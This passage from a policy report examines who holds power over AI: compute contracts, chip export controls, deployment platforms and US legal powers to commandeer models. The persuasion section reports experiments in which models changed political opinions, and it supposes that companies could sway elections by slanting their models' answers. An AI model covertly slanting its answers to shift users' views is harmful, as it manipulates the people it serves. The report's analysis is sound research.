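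The example uses the highest revenue Patel reports, and labs use much of their compute for research that doesn't bring in revenue yet. Forlini reports that Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026. At that ratio, 1,000 megawatts would bring in about $25 billion and the lab would lose $13 billion, still more than four times the host's loss.

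A contract can favour the host even when both sides have the same right to cancel. 龙 reports that either side can cancel Anthropic's deal with SpaceX with 90 days' notice. In the example, the host could find a new tenant within those 90 days and lose nothing. The lab would then go nine months without replacement compute, which would cost it $28.5 billion.

Different conditions can wipe out the host's advantage:

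| Situation | Lab loses | Host loses |
|---|---|---|
| Compute is scarce and the lab cannot move its work | $38 billion | $3 billion |
| The lab has other hosts and gives up only work worth $15 million a megawatt | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Glut: the lab needs a month to replace the compute, the host a year to find a tenant | $3.2 billion | $12 billion |

The middle row shows why a lab benefits from having several suppliers. If it loses one, it can move its most profitable customers to the others and stop the work it values least. To do this, it needs software that runs on all its suppliers' hardware, and the remaining suppliers must have enough capacity to take the work.

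A glut is more complicated than the table implies, because the lab could easily find new compute but would still owe its existing hosts for capacity it had promised to buy at the old price. Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's own customers, by contrast, can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and that the company is trying to move more of them to multi-year contracts. If enough of them left, Anthropic's hosts would gain power over it as creditors, but they would also have a lot to lose, because Google and Amazon alone are counting on $221 billion from it.

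Debt can matter more than the size of the loss. Suppose the host owes lenders and landlords $9 billion a year and has $1 billion in cash. With no tenant, it would run out of money in about six weeks, well before the three months are up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's funds at $131 billion, enough to survive a loss of $38 billion, while a host in debt might not survive a loss of $3 billion. The host's threat would therefore not be very believable. This is a concern for neoclouds. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* describes investors worrying about how much these companies have borrowed.

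Amazon could afford to lose the rent Anthropic pays for compute, but cutting Anthropic off would also hurt Amazon's cloud profits and its investment in the company. Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) found that the profit margins of Amazon's cloud business rose in early 2026 mainly because customers were spending more on Claude. SpaceX has less reason to hold back, since it competes with Anthropic and can end their contract. So far, the SpaceX deal is evidence that a host can charge a great deal for scarce compute, but not that it can dictate what a lab does with its models.

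### Owning, renting and controlling a data centre

A single data centre may involve one company that owns the building and its power connection, another that owns the chips and runs them, and a third that rents the computing. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, had $99.4 billion in unfulfilled contracts in March 2026. Measured AI reports that CoreWeave would serve these contracts from 49 data centres and leased essentially all of the sites. Former bitcoin miners own many of the buildings in this business.

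In a sudden dispute, the company that runs the network and manages the accounts has the most control. It can disconnect a tenant within minutes, whatever the contract says, and a court may take months to decide who was right. CoreWeave can cut off a lab quickly even though it owns almost none of the buildings it uses. A landlord could in principle turn off the power, but that would shut down everything in the building and might bring heavy penalties under the lease.

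Ownership matters more over several years, because the owner of a site with electrical power can decide who gets it when the lease ends. It is unclear how much leverage this gives owners. Infrastructure Investor's *Data centres hold 'golden ticket' to greater bargaining power* reports that scarce land and power have given data centre investors the upper hand, but a lawyer quoted by Bisnow says the largest cloud companies still dictate terms to landlords even when supply is short. Both could be right about different tenants, because a company with dozens of sites can turn down a bad lease more easily than one that urgently needs a single site. Creative Strategies' *The Hyperscaler Capacity Partner Hierarchy* suggests that hyperscalers do best with partners who supply the power and the building but leave the computers and customers to the hyperscalers.

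A long contract gives a renter some of the security of an owner, if the capacity exists. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* warns that compute under contract may not yet have permits or power. Anthropic is trying to get closer to ownership through Anthropic Direct, under which it will pay $125.2 billion over five-year leases. This should give Amazon, Google and Microsoft less opportunity to watch its work or raise its rent. But according to Forlini, outside partners will find the sites and manage the data centres, so another company could still turn the machines off in a sudden dispute.

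## Do chip chokepoints empower the firms or the states that regulate them?

The companies that make chips and chip-making machines want to sell them to almost anyone who can pay. When a country has lost access to them, it has usually been because a government blocked the sales. The United States has gone furthest, controlling many sales by foreign companies of goods that never pass through the country.

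### How a state takes over a monopoly it does not own

A government first needs jurisdiction over the company, or over something the company cannot work without. Nvidia is American, so American law binds it directly. ASML is Dutch, but the light source in its EUV machines comes from a subsidiary in San Diego.

The government then forbids exports unless the exporter has a licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security grants the licences. It released its first broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines on 7 October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Licences make a chokepoint selective, because officials can approve one buyer and refuse another. They also give officials information, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. Under conditions published in the Federal Register, a company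 applying to sell certain chips to China must list the remote users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or who have parent companies there.

American law can also cover goods that foreign companies make abroad. It normally exempts a foreign product if controlled American parts make up no more than a quarter of its value. But under the foreign direct product rule, a product with no American parts can need an American licence if its maker used certain American technology or equipment. Every advanced chip factory uses American equipment. The buyer's nationality can also matter more than its location. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a licence for advanced chips wherever the subsidiary is located.

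Finally, the state punishes violations. A deliberate breach of American export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, and the civil fine can reach twice the value of the sale. A foreign company may more greatly fear the Entity List, a blacklist of companies that the government considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Anyone supplying a listed company with goods covered by American export rules needs a licence, so a listing can cut the company off from suppliers in many countries.

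### ASML, TSMC and Nvidia

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to ship an EUV machine to China. American officials wanted to stop the sale but could not block it directly, because the machine had too little American content. They lobbied the Dutch government, which let the licence lapse in 2019. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

In October 2023 the United States extended its control over some of ASML's older machines by lowering the threshold for American content from a quarter to zero if they were going to advanced Chinese factories. In September 2024 the Dutch government introduced its own licences for those machines, which moved the decisions back to The Hague. That December the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) again extended American control over foreign-made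 chip equipment, but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had similar controls.

So the Dutch government could bargain over who issued the licences, but it had much less say over what they allowed. ASML could not refuse either government. It lost sales, though China still accounted for 36 per cent of its revenue in 2024 because Chinese factories were buying so many of its older machines. ASML has more influence over the Dutch government on other subjects. When the government feared in 2024 that the company would expand abroad, it set aside €2.5 billion for housing, transport and training around Eindhoven, near ASML's headquarters.

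In 2020, the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to chips for Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, and TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei that September. Huawei had provided about 14 per cent of TSMC's revenue, but other customers wanted the capacity, so the cutoff hurt Huawei much more than TSMC.

Taiwan's government also has power over TSMC. It limits which manufacturing technology the company may take abroad, and in 2025 it put Huawei on its own export blacklist. In September 2025 it restricted chip exports to South Africa because South Africa wanted to move Taiwan's representative office out of Pretoria, but it suspended the restrictions two days later. Taiwan sometimes refuses American demands, though its dependence on American weapons makes this risky. In 2025, under the threat of tariffs, TSMC promised to invest another $100 billion in Arizona. Taiwan's government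 then rejected a proposal by the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that the United States make half of the chips it uses and Taiwan make the other half.

Nvidia has no second government to bargain on its behalf. In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits on sales to China. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, largely for inventory and orders it could no longer use. In July the administration promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such chips in China. President Trump said he had first asked for 20 per cent.

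The deal's legal basis was doubtful. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for licence applications. But the companies with the most obvious reason to sue needed licences from the government they would be suing. Nvidia could not easily refuse Washington's terms, but the deal raised little money because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20.

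In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell a much stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent of the price. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. It also requires an independent laboratory to test each shipment before it leaves the United States. The chips come from Taiwan, so they must enter the country for testing, and Trump put a 25 per cent import tariff on them. This revenue gives the government a financial reason to approve sales that it once considered too dangerous.

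### The rule on renting chips

For years, Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could rent access to them in Malaysia. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 that providing cloud computing was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). On 19 November 2026, the United States narrowed this exception with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment.

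According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data centre that already has the chips later starts serving such customers. Foreign-made servers are covered too, since the rule has no minimum for American content.

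The threshold for significant compute is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 990 × 16, or 15,840, and about 760 H100s reach the threshold. At the efficiency assumed earlier, a customer with that many chips would need about 14 years for a training run of 10^26 operations, so the threshold covers even customers far too small to train a frontier model. Operators cannot stay below it by splitting chips between buildings that are linked to work as one. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

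The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the administration sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. Stan (2026) says in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that these must be monthly. According to Morrison Foerster, this exemption applies only to the five-country requirement, so an American cloud company renting large amounts of compute to Chinese customers would still face the licensing rule for data centres. Stan notes a separate exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. The rule also formally removed most of an earlier scheme for licensing chips worldwide, including its control on model weights.

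American hyperscalers are the companies most likely to gain. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can bring chips into Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian or Singaporean competitor has to apply for one and wait. American developers also gain if Chinese rivals have less compute for training. The effect on Nvidia is less clear, since the company loses some buyers but can probably sell the same chips elsewhere while they are scarce.

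Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, estimates that Chinese owners or tenants account for 32 per cent of data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. The figure could reach 63 per cent if every unidentified tenant is Chinese. She expects China-linked operators to lose most, because their main tenants need licences and they do not qualify for the exemption, but she leaves open whether American hyperscalers will take the space. US private equity firms could lose too. They own four of the region's ten largest operators, and all of them are considering selling just as buyers have become more cautious.

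Malaysia's response to a US export restriction illustrates how far American power extends. On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six related firms on the Entity List. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia's trade ministry then had data-centre operators instructed not to host or serve any of the seven. Malaysia had a lot to lose by refusing. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35 per cent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, the United States was its largest foreign investor, and Stan reports that countries which tolerate evasion may face import restrictions.

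### What Nvidia can get from Washington

Chip companies also influence the rules, for example by designing products that fall just outside them. Regulators can take a year to respond.

| Nvidia chip | How Nvidia dealt with the limits | What Washington did next |
|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 | Slowed the links between chips to below the 2022 limit | Rewrote the limits in October 2023 to cover both |
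| H20 | Cut the performance score to 2,368, just under a threshold of 2,400 | Required a licence in April 2025, then promised licences in July |
| H200 | Lobbied for permission without weakening the chip | Began case-by-case review in January 2026 |

By the end Nvidia did not need a weaker product, because the policy had changed. The company had other successes in 2025. It campaigned against the worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January, and the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the scheme. Nvidia also lobbied against the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip makers serve American buyers before Chinese ones, and Congress left the act out of its annual defence bill in December.

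It is hard to know how much of this Nvidia caused. Morrison Foerster mentions that allied governments, as well as industry, protested against the licensing scheme. Lutnick linked the return of the H20 to a deal with China over rare-earth magnets, which suggests that Washington was trading Nvidia's sales for something it wanted. Nvidia was pushing for decisions that the president already had other reasons to make.

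Nvidia also knows its customers better than the government does. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting its chips. Commerce Department investigators had been examining Megaspeed since 2024 on suspicion of diverting them. The Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises a New York Times account, based on unnamed officials, that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and cited an under secretary's permission. The department says it acted "strictly by the book", and no charges are public.

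This relationship became a scandal in November 2026. Huang resigned on 12 November after admitting an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. Four days later, the administration released its rule on renting chips, which *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes as the first policy response. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, not the agency that Nvidia usually dealt with.

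Nvidia's chair said the board would not rehire Huang, but the board reinstated him on 23 November under heavy pressure from Trump. The shares rose 31.5 per cent that day, adding nearly $1 trillion to the company's value, according to China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026). PBS News' *Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia sparks fury in Congress* (2026) reported that Trump said the board had done "what we wanted them to do".

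The president got his way against the board's stated position, although one could read this as Nvidia's victory, since he went to great lengths to restore its leader. Nvidia's size gives it some protection, because a government that worries about the stock market cannot treat a company worth trillions of dollars as just another exporter. That protection did not extend to the controls, at least in the short run. The United States blacklisted Megaspeed the day after Huang returned, and the new rule stayed in force.

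Congress was less friendly. Two House committees questioned Huang for 12 hours on 1 December. He said Nvidia had complied with export law and had not knowingly diverted chips (Associated Press, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated*). A senior Republican said Huang had "recanted" his position that there was little or no smuggling (Curi, 2026, *Willful blindness*). Two days later Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, told Huang he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter, and asked whether companies like Nvidia could handle sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Members of both parties wanted to pass the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop buyers from redirecting exported chips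 to China.

### How use wears a chokepoint out

Export controls raise the price that banned buyers will pay, which attracts smugglers. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The same day, Trump announced that Nvidia could legally sell the H200 to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of much larger deals, worth $12 billion, between Nvidia and Megaspeed, with some of the chips possibly going to China. Huang told the House committees that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any chips.

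Some evasion happens earlier, at the factory. In 2024, investigators who took apart a Huawei AI processor found a chip made by TSMC, apparently for another Chinese customer. The November rule tightens the checks that chip factories must make on such orders.

A country that cannot rely on foreign chips also has a strong reason to make its own. Three years after losing access to TSMC, Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. AI chips have been harder to replace. Garcia Herrero estimates that Huawei's Ascend 950DT and a chip from Cambricon, another Chinese company, perform 55 to 75 per cent below the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. At that level, China needs two to four of its own chips to match one H100. AI companies must also compete with phone and car makers for SMIC's limited capacity. The controls on ASML therefore help keep the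 controls on Nvidia effective, because SMIC could expand much faster with ASML's EUV machines.

Curi reports Huang's argument that excluding American suppliers could help Huawei grow. Nvidia profits if people believe this, but the argument is plausible because Huawei gets the customers and revenue that Nvidia loses. Still, Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 when Nvidia was allowed to sell it. China evidently wants its own chip industry even when it can buy American chips, so selling it more of them might slow its search for substitutes without ending it.

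China has also retaliated with its own chokepoints. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. In December 2024 it banned their export to the United States, a day after Washington announced new chip controls. It restricted seven rare earths in April 2025 in response to American tariffs, and some foreign car factories soon had to stop production because they lacked rare-earth magnets.

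In October 2025 China went further and adopted the American method, announcing that foreign companies would need its permission to export certain goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. The United States had just extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. After Trump met President Xi Jinping at the end of the month, China suspended its October rules, and Washington suspended its ownership rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). Nvidia's lobbying had won exceptions for particular chips, but China got the United States to suspend a control covering thousands of companies. The November 2026 rule may meet a similar response. Garcia Herrero points out that the trade truce ends on 10 January and that China's hold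 on rare earths still gives it a great deal of leverage.

### Nexperia

The American ownership rule also set off a dispute in the Netherlands. Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and appliances, many of which cost only a few cents. It is based in Nijmegen, but its owner, Wingtech, is a Chinese company on the Entity List. American officials had told the Dutch government in June 2025 that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to escape the restrictions.

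On 30 September, a day after the American rule appeared, the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law to give himself the power to block Nexperia's decisions. He said he feared that its chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe, and denied acting under American pressure. A week later, a Dutch court suspended the chief executive and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent management.

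China had already responded on 4 October by banning Nexperia's Chinese operation from exporting. Nexperia's factory in Dongguan packaged about 70 per cent of the company's chips, including chips whose silicon came from Europe. Car makers could not quickly approve replacements, and Honda halted production at a plant in Mexico. The Dutch state's new authority over Nexperia's management did not extend to the Dongguan factory.

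China began allowing exports for civilian use in November, after the truce with Washington, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November. But the court's measures stayed in place, and Nexperia split into two hostile halves. The Dutch side had stopped sending silicon wafers to Dongguan in October, so the factory there began looking for wafers in China.

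## How much power lies with those who control deployment and distribution?

The people who decide where to use a model are often not the ones who trained it. A developer's model may be able to assess disability claims, but only the benefits agency can stop a payment. An office-software company can give millions of employees an assistant and choose whose model it runs on. The argument that deployers hold the most power is that these decisions matter more than who has the best model, at least while several companies sell good ones.

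Platforms and governments both deploy AI, but their power comes from different sources. A platform, such as an operating system, app store, search engine or office suite, has users who would find it inconvenient to leave, while a government has legal authority and organisations that can use force.

### How a platform gets power over its suppliers

A platform's simplest advantage is that it sets the default assistant. Many people use whatever assistant is already on their phone or in their email, so the platform decides which developer gets the users who have no strong preference. The owner of an app store can also remove a rival's assistant from the store.

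Whether this gives a platform power over a developer depends on whether users would stay with the platform or follow the developer if the two split. Suppose 100 million people use an assistant in an office suite. The developer withdraws its model, and the suite's owner replaces it with a competitor's. If 10 million people leave the suite to follow the model, the owner loses 10 million users and the developer loses 90 million. If 70 million leave, the owner loses more users than the developer does.

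Microsoft looks strong by this measure, because a company with years of documents in Microsoft 365 won't move them just to get a different chatbot. TechTalks' *How the AI arms race moved from smart models to full-stack infrastructure* argues that Windows and Microsoft 365 give Microsoft a permanent route to users whoever wins the contest to build models. Microsoft's office assistant is far ahead of Google's among very large companies, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI models are the top favorites for enterprise users right now*.

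Deployers can also use data from their users to depend less on model developers. The coding tool Cursor began by passing programmers' requests to other companies' models. TechTalks reports that Cursor then used data from millions of coding sessions to adapt Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, into a cheaper model of its own. Programmers now use that model for routine work and save other companies' expensive frontier models for harder problems.

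Cursor could do this because someone else had published a good model. Meta once published its own models for a related reason. It didn't want other developers to be able to charge it heavily for the AI in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. But rivals learned from Meta's models and built better ones, and in April 2026 Meta released a closed model.

### Google's defaults and ChatGPT's head start

Google builds Gemini into its search engine, Android phones, the Chrome browser and its office software. OpenAI had to get most of its users to come to ChatGPT. Google isn't winning despite this advantage, which suggests that defaults don't decide everything.

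Gemini has gained a lot of ground on ChatGPT but has not overtaken it. *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* (林, 2026) reports that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users on 3 June 2026, about ten weeks before Google announced the same for the Gemini app. By July ChatGPT had a billion weekly users, which is harder to reach than a billion monthly users. In early November Adam Fry, an OpenAI executive, put ChatGPT's active users at 1.2 billion, according to *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026).

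In October, ChatGPT had 55.7 per cent of visits to generative AI websites, Gemini 24.2 per cent and Claude 11.5 per cent. Those three shares alone give a concentration index of about 3,820, more than twice the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. Gemini's share rose from 13.6 per cent a year earlier to about 27.8 per cent in May, then fell. Claude's share grew fivefold over the year, although Anthropic has no phone operating system or search engine through which to distribute it.

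These figures probably understate the power of defaults, because they leave out phone apps, the Gemini features in Gmail and Google Docs, and AI Mode in Google Search, which has more than a billion monthly users. Someone who reads an AI answer in a search engine may never have chosen an AI model. Fry said that ChatGPT now handles about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google, though Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that OpenAI has not explained the comparison.

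ChatGPT has also become a default. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 170 active users of AI assistants, a fairly tech-savvy group, and found that 82 per cent used at least two. Only 9 per cent of ChatGPT's users had switched to it from another assistant, compared with 31 per cent of Claude's, which suggests that people start with ChatGPT and then try others. OpenAI therefore has some of a platform's power as well as a developer's.

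### How often customers change models

Businesses also tend to add suppliers without dropping the old ones. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports a survey of chief information officers, and *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites figures on how many teams changed provider. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses records of what firms bought. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) studies open-source applications whose developers had to replace a model that was being shut down.

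| Customers | Evidence of choice | Evidence of attachment |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies (EMARKETER; *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*) | 81% use or test at least three families of models | 11% of teams changed provider in a year |
| Firms buying model access (Demirer and colleagues) | Share using several models rose from about 25% to 50% in two years | Most of these put over 90% of their use on one model |
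| Open-source applications (Kim) | 16% added a second provider | 8% switched provider |

Kim's result is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that deployers hold the power. An estimated 82 per cent of the changes came after the old model had shut down, when many of the applications had already broken. Yet the applications that broke were no more likely to leave the developer. A developer can evidently make small customers rewrite their software on its schedule and keep nearly all of them. But most were moving to a newer model from the same company, often by changing little more than a name in the code. They might have behaved differently if the developer had tripled its price or refused to serve them.

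Market shares can also shift a lot when few companies switch suppliers, because companies that keep their old supplier can give most of their new business to another. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, Anthropic's share of business spending on language models rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 40 per cent in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50 to 27 per cent. These shares are uncertain, since OpenAI has 56 per cent in EMARKETER's survey.

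Customers have been less loyal on OpenRouter, where they can change models easily. Closed models handled about 80 per cent of its traffic between May and September 2025, even though they cost $1.86 per million tokens (fragments of words), compared with $0.23 for open models. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American developers had 23 per cent of the traffic, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

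Some switching costs are smaller than they look. A provider can store a long conversation in processed form and charge very little to continue it. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) found that sending a 100,000-token conversation to a competitor cost about 25 times as much as continuing it with the original provider. But the competitor's price was 44 per cent lower than the original provider's price for reading the conversation afresh, and the competitor could then store the conversation too.

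Customising a model makes it harder to replace. In Kim's data, applications that only sent prompts to a model typically needed six new lines of code to switch models, while those that had trained a customised version needed nearly 700, because the customisation was lost with the old model. Forrester's *AI Powers A New Computing Ecosystem* warns that alliances between cloud companies and developers could also make it harder to use other models.

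A deployer's power depends at least as much on the task as on the software. A bank that wants its letters summarised can choose among dozens of models and bargain over the price. Until GPT-5.5 came out, a cyberdefence agency that wanted the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview had to ask Anthropic for access. Deployers depend on a developer when their work needs the best model, and only for as long as that developer leads.

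### What a government can do with the same model

A government has the advantage of being able to act on what a model produces. Suppose a benefits agency has a model score a million recipients for signs of fraud, then suspends payments to the 2 per cent with the highest scores. Those 20,000 people must now appeal. If the agency lowers the threshold to include 4 per cent, it suspends payments to 40,000 people with the same model. The developer influences who gets a high score, but the agency decides what happens to people with high scores and who bears the burden of proof.

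The same is true of police who use a model to choose whom to search, or an army that uses one to choose targets. A company could use the same model to produce the same list, but it would have no officers to send. Forethought's scenario of robot soldiers trained to obey a head of state is an extreme case. A government can also decide whether anyone else may deploy AI in work that requires a licence, such as medicine.

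Ministries can become dependent on a supplier too. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over the terms on which the military could use the company's model. But a government, unlike an ordinary customer, can change the laws its supplier works under. Governments are more often held back as deployers by slowness than by dependence on a supplier.

### Do institutions limit what AI can do?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that slow institutions limit the effects of AI in general. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes a long chain of causes between a new capability and its effect on society. A developer invents a method, someone builds a useful product with it, people learn to use the product, and organisations and laws change to allow its full use. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen. American air traffic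 control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks.

If the main limits on AI adoption lie outside the technology, better AI would not remove them, and a short lead in models is worth much less than it seems. A developer six months ahead gains little from a hospital that takes five years to change its procedures, and the hospital's managers have plenty of time to choose a supplier and set conditions.

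One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples suggests that the company controlling a product can change what people use without waiting for them to change their habits. Nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users were using them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor draw a slightly different conclusion from this figure, that access is not the same as use. When OpenAI then released GPT-5, which automatically chose when to think, use rose dramatically.

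The main reply is that capable agents may need fewer institutions to cooperate. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for attackers, noting in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* that an attacker can do harm without going through slow organisational adoption. Lawful agents can also skip some of it. Gemini can already carry out tasks across more than 40 apps on an Android phone, as 林 reports, so it can use a shop's or an airline's existing app. New companies can also organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from companies that are slow to adopt it.

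This reply works better for some kinds of power than for others. An agent can file a benefits claim without the agency's help, but it cannot approve one. An agent that works through a phone's apps still needs permission from whoever controls the phone's operating system, so it may avoid one gatekeeper by relying on another. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticise writers who imagine AI as a universal solvent for human institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

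### Persuasion and the size of the audience

In political persuasion, distribution might matter more than having the best model. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 models, which tried to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement before and after the conversation. Training a model with ten times as much compute increased its persuasive effect by only about 1.6 percentage points. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had post-trained them differently.

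The team also took a small open-weight model and had a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 replies at each turn. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as an earlier version of GPT-4o. A campaign therefore doesn't need a frontier developer's permission to get a persuasive model.

Frontier models are nevertheless very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters who had prepared for about eight hours and could win bonuses. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. It wrote about 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and lost its advantage over coached debaters when the researchers limited it to human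 length and speed. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much it changed opinions better than the number of accurate claims did.

In another of their experiments, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. This result counts somewhat against their prediction, but giving up part of a pound is a small sacrifice.

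Most of AI's effect on opinions faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. If a tenth of an electorate had one such conversation that long before a vote, the average opinion would have moved by about 0.2 points by polling day. The same conversations just before the vote might move it by 1.3 points, which could matter in a close referendum. These estimates assume that voters respond like the paid survey participants, whose conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

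In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found that talking to an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points in another. Eight strategies all worked, with effects from 16.2 to 23.7 points, so the researchers suggest that the main bottleneck may be getting people to talk to the AI at all.

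A campaign has to find an audience for its chatbot, whereas OpenAI and Google already have one. Even if every campaign had equal access to their models, these companies could influence a contest by deciding which positions the models will argue for. The experiments tested models that were instructed to persuade, so they provide little evidence about what a company could achieve by slightly slanting its models' ordinary answers. Each answer would presumably have a much smaller effect, but the same person might read thousands of them.

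## What legal powers let a state redirect or seize compute, models and deployment?

Governments can sometimes use the law to get what an AI company refuses to sell them. In the United States, the president has to rely on older powers designed for steel mills, radio stations and foreign enemies, because Congress has never passed a law specifically for taking over a data centre or a model. Each of these powers covers only part of the AI supply chain.

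### Ordering a company to supply

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president make a company fill one order ahead of all its others if he considers that necessary for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, calls this power well established, and the government regularly uses it in defence buying, including for software and IT services. The power suits compute well because the Pentagon could order a cloud company to run the Pentagon's work first, and a developer renting the same chips would have to wait. The developer probably couldn't win damages from the cloud company, because the act protects companies that obey such orders.

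The same part of the act lets the president require a company to accept a contract. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. During the Korean War, the government used this allocation power to ration copper and aluminium between military and civilian buyers. It could in principle ration AI chips too, but governments have used the power so little since then that nobody knows how broadly courts would let them apply it.

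Models are a harder case, and much depends on what the government asks for. It might want the model a company already sells, but without the contract terms that forbid certain uses. The government would call that the same product on different terms, while the company would say it sells no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein, a law professor who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favours the government here. If the government wanted the model retrained to stop refusing certain requests, that would look much more like a new product. The act does not clearly require companies to make things they don't ordinarily supply, although some federal agencies believe it does. Forced retraining might also violate the company's freedom of speech, if courts regard training decisions as expression.

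Another part of the act lets the government demand information. The Biden administration's 2023 order relied on it to require companies to report large training runs and the results of safety tests. Such demands let officials learn about a model but don't give them the right to use it.

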